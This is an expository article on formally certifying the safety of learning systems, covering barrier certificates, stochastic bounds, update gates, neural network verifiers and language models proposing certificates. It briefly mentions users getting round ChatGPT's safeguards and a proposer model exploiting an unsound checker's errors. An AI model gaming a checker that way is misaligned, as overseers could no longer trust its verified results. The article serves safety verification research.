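# Formal safety certification of reasoning systems: safe regions, attractors and conditions on learning

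## What it means to certify a system that learns

Formal safety certification means trying to prove that a system has a stated safety property, under stated assumptions, in a form others can check. Control engineers do this for robots and drones. Systems that reason in language and keep learning are harder to certify because they change while people are using them.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a learning system with access to a company's computers will never reach a state in which the company's backups are gone. A long record of good behaviour would support the claim but not prove it. To prove it, the developer would have to define what counts as a state, specify which states are forbidden, describe how the system gets from one state to the next, and explain why the argument covers states that nobody has yet seen.

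### The basic terms

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses a simple example that can illustrate all the definitions, in which a body with limited braking moves along a line towards a wall. The body could be a cart whose motor can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second.

The *state* is everything that determines what the system does next. For the cart, this is its distance from the wall and its speed, since distance alone doesn't determine where the cart will be a second later. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through, for example 3 metres from the wall and approaching at 2 metres per second, then 1.5 metres away at 1 metre per second, then 1 metre away and standing still. The *specification* is the precise statement of the property, here that the distance never falls below zero. The *world model* is the mathematical description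 of the system and its surroundings on which a proof depends. The cart's world model includes the laws of motion and the braking limit, but not the possibility of ice on the track.

A *certificate* is an object, such as a function, a proof or a statistical test result, that a checker can use to confirm the property under the assumptions. For a cart approaching a wall, the inequality p ≥ v²/2 is a certificate, where p is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks the certificate against the specification and the world model. Here it is a line of algebra showing that full braking never breaks the inequality. The inequality also excludes states that meet the specification but make a collision unavoidable. A cart 1 metre from the wall and closing at 2 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it will in about 0.6 seconds even under full braking.

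A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that lacks the property being checked, and *complete* if it approves every system that has it. Neither is enough alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that searching for a counterexample, and approving the system if none is found, is a complete method, because a system with no counterexamples always passes. The method is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample. Most adversarial testing of AI systems works this way.

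Methods that compute guaranteed outer limits on a neural network's outputs are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but they can be incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks' decisions, describes how the limits can be too loose to settle a property that is true, in which case the result is "don't know". An incomplete verifier is inconvenient but still usable for certification, whereas an unsound one is useless. A language model that grades another model's answers has no guarantee of soundness, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls it a "judge" and reserves "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees.

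### The three parts of a safety guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a quantitative safety guarantee as the joint product of a specification, a verifier and a world model, with a condition on each:

1. The specification encodes criteria for the risk that society will accept, ideally settled by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier delivers a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
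3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its surroundings that matter to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions) and a world model. That number might be the probability that the backups survive the year. The verifier computes or estimates it, and the guarantee holds if the result falls in a permitted range. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because a single distribution would force the developer to put a precise probability on things nobody knows.

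The third condition is the hardest to meet. If the world model omits an old maintenance script that empties a folder every Sunday, the backups can still be deleted even if the proof about them has no errors. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate world model for an open-ended setting.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated attacks that use the system's internal states. Only the top three levels count as strong. At level 8, a finite run gives a known limit on how much of the state space remains unexamined. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read and check.

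### Cases nobody tried

A passed test, a statistical bound and a proof differ most in what they imply about untried cases. A passed test alone implies nothing about them, because it shows only that the system behaved well on the inputs it was given. As Kim remarks, a system that has succeeded in a million trials can fail on the next one. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

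A statistical bound adds the assumption that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Under that assumption, it limits the failure rate across untried cases as a group. Kaur (2026) calculates the required sample sizes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100, its chance of getting through 299 prompts without one is 0.99 to the power 299, or about 5 percent. A clean run of that length therefore rules out a 1 percent harm rate with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean prompts.

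If a car drives a million miles without intervention, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such a car probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that fails exactly that often, on average, would still complete a million miles without failing 37 percent of the time.

The approach provides little evidence about rare harms. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000 and finds that 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the worse rate by 0.77, which would move an even bet to about 43 percent. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result divides those odds by nearly 14. Kaur sets two conditions besides sample size. The test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, which they don't if an attacker chooses the deployment inputs, and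 success must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test.

A proof covers each untested case individually. The inequality for the cart holds for infinitely many starting states, including any an adversary would choose, and it requires no assumption about how often each state occurs. But the proof covers nothing outside the world model, and its premises still need checking. Kim shows that a safety theorem can become empty if its author assumes that some controller keeps the system in the safe set, then concludes that the system stays there.

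Learning is a problem for all three kinds of evidence. The 299 clean prompts are evidence about one version of the weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. After an update the developer has a different system, and the earlier results did not come from it.

### Three dynamics in one language model

For a language model even the word "state" is ambiguous. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, separates three processes, each with its own state and its own notion of a step. In their plainest form they look like this:

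| Process | State | One step | What "stays in a safe region" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, over layers ℓ | h, the internal vectors for all tokens of the input | h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ); θ, ℓ) | For every permitted input, the vectors remain within stated limits up to the last layer |
| Generation, over tokens n | s, the whole text so far | s(n+1) = s(n) followed by y, with y sampled from softmax(z(s(n); θ)/T) | The text never comes to contain a forbidden passage or command, or does so with at most a stated probability |
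| Training, over updates t | θ, the weights | θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t) | Every version of the weights belongs to a set whose behaviour meets the specification |

A token is a word or piece of a word. In the first equation, f is the change one layer makes. In the second, z is a list of scores for the possible next tokens, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. In the third, g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the current batch of data rises fastest, and η is the step size.

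The forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100, so a proof only has to establish which outputs a given set of inputs can produce in that many steps. Generation has no natural end. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the full distribution can produce any finite text. The developer therefore can't truthfully claim that the model will never produce a particular text, and must either bound the probability or block certain tokens or commands outright. For training, the safe region consists of weights, but whether weights are safe depends on how the model behaves in the other two processes. A proof has to cover every set of weights in the region and, for each of them, every text the model might encounter. The backups are in none of the three state spaces, so a proof about them also needs a world model that connects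 a command in the text to what happens on a disk.

In the textbook picture the processes are at least separable. Generation leaves the weights alone, so a developer can freeze them, certify the frozen model, and repeat the work after the next round of training. In-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, already blurs this. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that part of a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a certain change to the block's weights. Write W for the weight matrix, a for the attention layer's output without that part of the prompt, and δ for the difference the part makes. The equivalent change is

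ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

If W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 2), then the only non-zero entry of ΔW is a 2 in the lower left corner, and (W + ΔW)a = (1, 2). This equals W(a + δ), the output of W with the prompt in place. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the kind of block used in Google's Gemma models. The result means that frozen weights are no reason to assume fixed behaviour. It does not mean that prompting is training, because the computer never carries out the update and ΔW differs from one token to the next. A certificate that holds for all prompts already allows for changes in behaviour caused by the prompt, unlike one that rests on short prompts.

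Self-training removes the separation between training and use, because the text a model generates becomes the data for its next update. Work on updating models during use is growing. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts some of a model's weights while it runs, as a replacement for the "train then deploy" routine. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training data and then makes lasting changes to its weights.

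In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) let models generate about 100,000 tokens, taking one training step on each chunk of 1,024, and compared them with models that read their own output in the same way but discarded the updates. Keeping the updates worsened prediction of human-written text by 3.01, 6.00 and 0.40 nats in models labelled 125M, 760M and 3B. A worsening of 3 nats means that the correct next token gets about a twentieth of its former probability, on a geometric average. When a frozen copy wrote the text and a separate model learned from it, over 98 percent of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models, so the harm came almost entirely from the feedback loop between generating and learning, rather than from the text being synthetic. Models that kept their updates performed about as well as those that discarded them for roughly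 the first 8,000 generated tokens, so a test that ended there would have passed a system that later failed.

### Three properties to certify

The claim about the backups can fail in more than one way, so supporting it requires more than one property. The most direct property is that the system stays in a safe region, meaning that no trajectory from any permitted starting state reaches a forbidden state.

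A system can stay in its safe region and still get stuck. An *attractor* is a state, cycle or larger set that nearby trajectories approach and then do not leave, and it is *pathological* if the specification counts it as a failure. The self-training models in Luo and colleagues' experiment ended up writing almost nothing but repetitions, and a filter for forbidden sentences might not flag any of them. Avoiding such an attractor is a separate property, and failures are in one respect harder to observe. A single forbidden state shows that a system has left its region, but no one can tell from a finite log whether a loop would have lasted forever or ended a thousand tokens later.

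The remaining property is that learning changes the system's policy only when stated conditions hold. An *update gate* is the rule for deciding whether to install a proposed change. If the weights start in a safe set and the gate admits only changes that keep them there, they stay there through any number of updates. Luo and colleagues tried a modest gate that kept an update only after checking the new weights on independent human-written text. This reduced the average damage in the two smaller models to 0.07 and −0.02 nats.

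All three ideas are older than language models. In an 1892 thesis on the stability of motion, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system settles down without solving its equations, by finding a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, applied the idea to safety with the barrier certificate, a function whose zero level separates the unsafe states from every trajectory that begins in a permitted state. The conditional update goes back at least to Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, who designed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, meaning that it scores higher on a utility function the builder supplies. A rewrite can therefore pass the test and still be dangerous if the builder left safety out of the function.

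## Staying in a safe region: invariant sets and barrier certificates

A set of states is *safe* if it contains no state that the specification forbids, and *invariant* if no trajectory leaves it. Safety depends only on the specification and invariance only on the dynamics, so a set can have either property without the other.

Take a system whose state is a single number x, and whose next state is

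x' = x + 0.1(x − x³),

with every x ≤ 0 unsafe. The set of all positive numbers is safe, but it is not invariant, because a system at x = 4 moves to 4 + 0.1(4 − 64) = −2. The single state x = −1 is invariant, since the formula maps −1 to itself, but it is unsafe. A proof of safety for all time needs a set that is both safe and invariant and that contains every permitted starting state.

Many systems also have a choice of action. A set is *controlled invariant* if at every state in it some available action keeps the system inside. The cart from the earlier example, with distance p from the wall and speed v, can stay in the set p ≥ v²/2 by braking, but a motor that accelerates at the wrong moment will drive it out. A proof of controlled invariance thus shows only that a safe action exists. If a controller always picks a safe action, the set becomes invariant for the cart and controller together.

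Engineers often build such a controller as a filter. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. A function h measures the safety margin and is nonnegative inside the safe set. At each step, another program proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that leaves at least a fixed fraction of the current margin. The margin can therefore shrink no faster than geometrically and never becomes negative.

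### The barrier theorem

An invariant set usually contains infinitely many states, so nobody can check them one by one. A barrier certificate describes the set by the sign of a function instead. Write f(x) for the state that follows x. A function B is a barrier certificate if

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, also B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

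These conditions imply safety by induction. B is at most zero at the start. If it is at most zero after n steps, the condition on f makes it at most zero after n + 1 steps, so it is at most zero after any number of steps. Every unsafe state has B > 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, even though the checker has examined only a single step.

In continuous time, f(x) is the velocity of the state rather than its next value, and the condition on f changes. B must be differentiable, and wherever B(x) = 0 it must satisfy

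∇B(x) · f(x) < 0.

The left side is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory, so B must be falling whenever it is zero. Suppose a trajectory started with B ≤ 0 and later had B > 0. Because B changes continuously, there would be a last moment before then when B was zero. B would be positive immediately afterwards, so its rate of change at that moment could not be negative, which contradicts the condition.

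The strict inequality matters. If x moves to the right at speed 1 and the unsafe states are x > 0, then B(x) = x³ has a rate of change of zero at x = 0, but the system still enters the unsafe region. The function f does not have to be a simple formula. It could contain a neural network, or describe how a language model's state changes from one token to the next, and the conditions would be the same but much harder to check.

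### A worked example

Return to x' = x + 0.1(x − x³), and let the system start anywhere in [0.5, 1.1]. The candidate certificate is

B(x) = (x − 0.1)(x − 1.2),

which is at most zero exactly on the interval [0.1, 1.2]. That interval contains all the starting states. For x ≤ 0 both factors are negative, so B is positive, and in fact at least 0.12.

It remains to show that the interval maps into itself. The slope of the map is 1.1 − 0.3x², which is at least 0.668 on the interval, so the map is increasing there and only the endpoints need checking. They go to

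0.1 + 0.1(0.1 − 0.001) = 0.1099 and 1.2 + 0.1(1.2 − 1.728) = 1.1472.

Every state in [0.1, 1.2] therefore moves to a state in [0.1099, 1.1472], which lies inside the original interval. The system never reaches x ≤ 0.

The same B works for the continuous-time system with velocity x − x³, where the check takes two multiplications. The rate of change of B is −1.1 × 0.099 at x = 0.1 and 1.1 × (−0.528) at x = 1.2, both of which are negative.

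Some discrete-time papers, such as *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), impose a stronger condition, that B never increase from one step to the next at any state. The B above fails this condition. From x = 0.65, where B is lowest, the system moves to about 0.688 and B rises from −0.3025 to about −0.3011. The rise is harmless because B is still far below zero, but a checker using the stronger condition would reject this valid certificate.

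The gap between the two intervals also determines how much error in the world model the proof can tolerate. If a disturbance shifts the state up or down by at most 0.0099 at each step, the next state is still at least 0.1099 − 0.0099 = 0.1, and the margin at the upper end is larger. The interval therefore stays invariant even if an adversary chooses every disturbance. With a slightly larger limit, the adversary could push a system at 0.1 out of the interval in one step.

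### When the disturbance has no limit

Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so from any state in [0.1, 1.2], each step has at least some fixed probability q > 0 of pushing the system out of the interval. The probability of staying inside for n steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The system eventually leaves with probability 1, and Cosner and colleagues point out that the same holds for any bounded set under unbounded noise.

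"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Near x = 1, the map shrinks any deviation to about 0.8 of its size, so with noise of standard deviation 0.01 per step, the state stays within about 0.017 of 1 most of the time. The edge at 1.2 is about 12 times that distance from 1. In this case, a developer needs a bound on the probability of failure, usually over a stated period.

We can bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set with an inequality that *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) traces to Ville in 1939. Let v be a nonnegative function of the state whose average over the possible next states is at most its present value. Then the probability that v ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. If v is at least λ at every state outside the safe set, the probability of ever leaving the set has the same bound.

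A gambler who starts with £10, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 10 percent chance of ever holding £100. This limit depends on the ban on borrowing, because a gambler with unlimited credit who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin is certain to reach £100 eventually.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives a short proof that freezes the process when v first reaches λ. The average of v in the frozen process still cannot grow, so after N steps it is at most the starting value. Since v is at least λ in the runs that have frozen and at least zero in the others, the average is also at least λ times the probability of having frozen by then. The probability of reaching λ within N steps is therefore at most the starting value divided by λ. This bound is the same for every N, so it holds for all time.

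No such v can give a useful bound for all time in the Gaussian example, because exit is certain and the true probability is 1. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, therefore let v grow a little. If its average rises by at most c per step, the probability that it reaches 1 within T steps is at most

v(start) + cT.

This follows from applying Ville's inequality to v + c(T − k), where k is the number of steps taken, because the second term falls at each step by exactly as much as v is allowed to rise.

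For the worked map with noise of standard deviation 0.01, take v(x) = (x − 1)² and start between 0.9 and 1.1. The starting value is at most 0.01, and v is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the map never moves the state further from 1, so the only growth in the average comes from the variance of the noise, which is 0.01² = 0.0001 per step. Over 1,000 steps the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most

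0.01 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.11,

or 11 percent. After 9,900 steps the bound reaches 100 percent and is worthless.

Replacing (x − 1)² with e raised to the power 100(x − 1)² shows that the true probability is far smaller than 11 percent. The new function starts at no more than e and is at least e⁸¹ once the state has left the interval from 0.1 to 1.9. While the state stays inside, the function grows on average by a factor of at most 1.0102 per step. Dividing out that growth and applying Ville's inequality gives a bound of e × 1.0102¹⁰⁰⁰ / e⁸¹ for the same 1,000 steps, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Both calculations use the same system and noise, so a weak bound may reflect a poor choice of certificate rather than a dangerous system.

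Both calculations check growth only inside an interval. This is enough because each function is at or above its boundary value everywhere outside the interval, so the process has already frozen by the time the state gets there. Without this property the argument would fail, because noise could carry the state out of the checked region and then to an unsafe state. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) notes that an earlier use of the finite-horizon bound assumed that the state never leaves the region. Gaussian noise violates that assumption whenever the region is bounded.

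### Finding a certificate

With one state variable, a person can guess B by looking at the map, but with six this is rarely possible. Most research on barrier certificates is about how to find B.

The classical method, sum-of-squares optimisation, applies when f and B are polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as 2x² − 2x + 1 = x² + (x − 1)², cannot be negative. Finding such a decomposition means finding a symmetric matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and reproduces the polynomial's coefficients. For this polynomial, the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). These matrix problems are called semidefinite programs, and computers can solve them efficiently.

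To prove an inequality only on a region, the method adds nonnegative multiples of the expressions that define the region. In the worked example the unsafe region is where −x ≥ 0, and

B(x) = x² + 1.3(−x) + 0.12.

Every term on the right is zero or more in that region and the last is positive, so B is positive there.

The condition on the dynamics is harder to handle. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, write it in continuous time as ∇B · f − λB < 0 throughout the domain, for some polynomial λ. Where B = 0, this reduces to the condition in the theorem. Because B and λ are both unknown and multiplied together, the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Fixing λ in advance makes the search tractable but may exclude every valid B.

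Developers can also train a neural network to serve as B. They sample many states, penalise the network wherever a condition fails, and adjust its weights until no sample fails. This does not by itself prove that the conditions hold everywhere, because a condition can fail between samples. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses samples to derive an upper bound on the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory from the same distribution.

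Samples of a system's behavior can prove safety when combined with other knowledge about the system. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, study networks whose components are monotone, meaning that raising a component's state or inputs never lowers its next state. For such a component, the next states from two opposite corners of a box bound the next state from every point inside it. Alavi and colleagues certified a model of a gene network with 50 components in 15 minutes, using 3,100 samples. The proof assumes that the components are monotone, which the samples do not establish.

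Counterexample-guided search combines guessing with exact checking. Suppose the first candidate in the worked example is (x + 0.1)(x − 1.2). The checker finds that x = 0 violates a condition, because that state is unsafe but the candidate is negative there. The search program adds x = 0 to its list of states, proposes a new candidate that is positive there, and tries again. It stops when the checker proves that no violation exists.

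The checker is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The user gives it the negation of each condition, such as "B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f(x)) > 0". If the solver proves that no x satisfies the negation, the condition holds everywhere. With a proof assistant such as Lean, someone has to supply a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference.

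### Language models as proposers

This kind of search needs good guesses, and language models can supply them. Taheri and colleagues built BarrierBench to measure this ability on 100 systems with one to eight state variables, 68 of which need a controller as well as a certificate. In their set-up, a language model is given a similar problem that it has already solved, proposes a B, and receives any violations. The software first tests each candidate on 5,000 sampled states, which takes little compute, and sends only those that pass to an SMT solver.

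This procedure solved 90 of the 100 problems with Claude Sonnet 4 as the proposer, compared with 41 when the same model received a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, the number solved rose from 17 to 46. Both models are now well behind the best available. The ten problems left unsolved with Claude Sonnet 4 involved complicated dynamics, including mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. Sometimes the model found no valid candidate, and sometimes the solver ran out of time on one.

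The software also used Taylor approximations in place of functions that a solver could not handle. The solver's result then applies to the approximation, and holds for the real system only if someone also bounds the error.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) closed that gap by leaving every condition unchanged. Its software sends each condition to an SMT solver or to Lean, where a language model writes the proof and revises it in response to error messages. One example has a cosine in its dynamics and an unbounded state space. SMT solvers settled three of its four conditions, but the only solver that could accept the fourth ran out of time. The model then proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

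On a new set of 105 problems, the system found verified certificates for 81, compared with 63 when the model got only one proposal and no feedback. These include certificates of convergence to a target as well as barriers. The system also solved eight of the ten problems left over from BarrierBench.

Cao and colleagues ran five older methods on the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle. The methods verified 19 problems by their own standards, but only 11 of the 19 certificates passed a recheck against the exact conditions. The other eight had relied on numerical tolerances or relaxed conditions, so a method can appear to succeed when it has verified something slightly different.

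Language models can be used for safety proofs even though they make mistakes in mathematics, because a sound checker never accepts a false certificate, wherever it came from. A bad proposer wastes computing time, and at worst the search ends without a certificate. Ren and Zhao rely on this when they fine-tune a language model to propose B. Fixing B removes the product of unknowns and leaves a convex problem that a standard solver can check.

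This argument fails if the checker is even slightly unsound. A checker that wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 false certificates, independently each time, has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one among 1,000 false proposals. A proposer that learns from the checker's verdicts could raise this chance by exploiting the errors the checker misses.

The proposer must also be unable to change the statement it has to prove. Cao and colleagues lock the theorem statement, so the model can write only the proof, and they reject proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. The guarantee still covers only what the specification mentions. If the model also proposes the controller, the proof will show that the controller avoids the unsafe set, but it may still waste fuel or never complete its task.

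### When a certificate must exist

If a search for a certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe and have a certificate that the search missed. It would help to know that every safe system has a certificate.

Ratschan (2017) observes in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that the set of all states reachable from the permitted starting states is always invariant, and that it contains no unsafe state if the system is safe. In discrete time, every safe system therefore has a barrier certificate, the function equal to −1 on the reachable set and 1 elsewhere. But writing that function down requires knowing the reachable set, which usually nobody can compute.

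In continuous time the certificate must also be differentiable and falling wherever it is zero, and some safe systems have no such function. For example, a system that starts in [0, 1] and never moves is safe if the unsafe region is x ≥ 2. A certificate B would have to be at most zero at 1 and positive at 2, so by continuity it would equal zero at some point in [1, 2). But the system doesn't move, so B's rate of change at that point is zero and B isn't falling there.

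This system is only barely safe. If the world model missed a constant drift to the right, however slow, the state would eventually reach 2. Ratschan proves that a barrier certificate must exist when the system stays safe under some small error of this kind in the dynamics, provided that the set of safe states is bounded and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges. The robustness condition is a mild restriction in practice, since no engineer should trust a system that an arbitrarily small modelling error could make unsafe.

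For random systems in discrete time, *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) proves that the system stays safe forever with probability at least ε if and only if there is a nonnegative function of the state that does not grow in expectation inside the safe set, is at least 1 outside it, and starts at no more than 1 − ε. When the system is this safe, the probability of eventually leaving the safe set, as a function of the current state, always meets these conditions, but like the reachable set, it is generally unknown.

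These results guarantee that a certificate exists, but it may not have a convenient form. A search restricted to polynomials of degree four will miss a certificate of degree six. Failure to find a polynomial certificate therefore does not show that the system is unsafe, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out.

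## Proving safety when the system contains a neural network

Barrier conditions are easy to check when the dynamics f follow a short formula. In the worked example, f was increasing on the interval, so checking the two endpoints was enough. If a neural network chooses the system's actions, f contains the network, whose output can switch between rising and falling at many places inside the region. The condition could then fail at an unchecked point even if it holds at the endpoints and at a million points between them.

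Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons have positive sums, the network becomes a linear function, which a standard solver can check quickly. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of positive and non-positive sums, too many to check one by one.

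Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output satisfy given linear inequalities, so a fast method that works for every such network is unlikely to exist. The problem is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can check this clause by computing max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Further neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero.

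The result covers the worst case for a verifier that must give an exact answer about a single pass through the network. It does not rule out fast proofs for the networks people actually train, and it does not apply to a verifier that may return "unknown". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that no counterexample exists may be extremely long.

### Bounds for a network with two neurons

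Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

It outputs 0 for negative inputs, returns inputs between 0 and 0.5 unchanged, and outputs 0.5 for larger inputs. The true range of y is therefore [0, 0.5].

*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed limits on the output, layer by layer, from limits on the input. The simplest version uses intervals. The first neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]. This interval is sound but three times as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same x. An output of −0.5 would require both x ≤ 0, for the first neuron to output 0, and x = 1, for the second to output 0.5.

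Linear bounds keep some of that information. Over the whole input range, the first neuron's output lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above any line sx with a slope s between 0 and 1. The second lies below (x + 1)/4 and above s(x − 0.5). Choosing s = 1/4 for the lower limit on y and s = 1/2 for the upper limit gives

y ≥ x/4 − (x + 1)/4 = −0.25 and y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

These are the best slopes. With s = 1 the lower limit would be −1, which is worse than the interval result. The range is still twice as wide as it should be because straight lines fit poorly around a bend, a problem that arises only at neurons whose sum could be positive or negative.

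*Branch-and-bound* removes the bends by splitting the problem, here by dividing the input range at x = 0. For negative x, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and the second lies between x − 0.5 and x/2, so y ≥ x/2 ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0.5. A single split therefore gives the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.5.

In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds, splits on a neuron whose sign is undecided, and repeats until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. But each split can double the number of pieces, so hard cases can take exponential time.

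The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods on graphics processors and searches for good slopes automatically. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that the program won the main competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2025. The paper also describes a newer addition to the program, which uses the constraints from each split to cut away parts of the input region that need no further work.

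### What network verifiers can settle

The competition is open to any tool that can read a network and a property in standard file formats. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026 and used the same file formats. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's aim as an objective comparison of speed and scalability.

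In 2025 the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 problems in the regular track. The table gives its results on six benchmarks from both tracks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Advice follows stated rules over a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
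| cersyve, safety certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | Certificate conditions hold at every state in a region | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the right class | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes never alter the label | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes never alter the label | 137 | 38 | 25 |
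| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels never alter the label | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verification methods have improved much since they were first tried on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu verification problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

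The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a verification problem is. A problem with a large network can be easy if only one pixel changes, because most neurons then keep the same sign for every allowed value of that pixel. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could verify, so the table underestimates the share of ordinary images that can be verified.

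The cersyve benchmark combines a barrier certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics into one network, so that an ordinary network verifier can check the certificate's conditions. The systems in the benchmark have two to six state variables.

The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to language, but its proofs cover only a small classifier. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any real sentence.

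### When the verifier is wrong

A proof's reliability depends on the verifier. The competition's strict scoring rule counted a counterexample only if the organisers' computer reproduced the violation exactly. Under this rule, 62 answers in the regular track were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers also tried allowing a tolerance of one millionth, because the same input can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a real violation on one machine may disappear on another. With this tolerance, the total rose to 495.

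SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495 errors. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme ones and approves the network if it finds no violation. Its developer labels these approvals unsound. The other errors came from CORA (20), NNV (19), NeuralSAT (17) and PyRAT (2). α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

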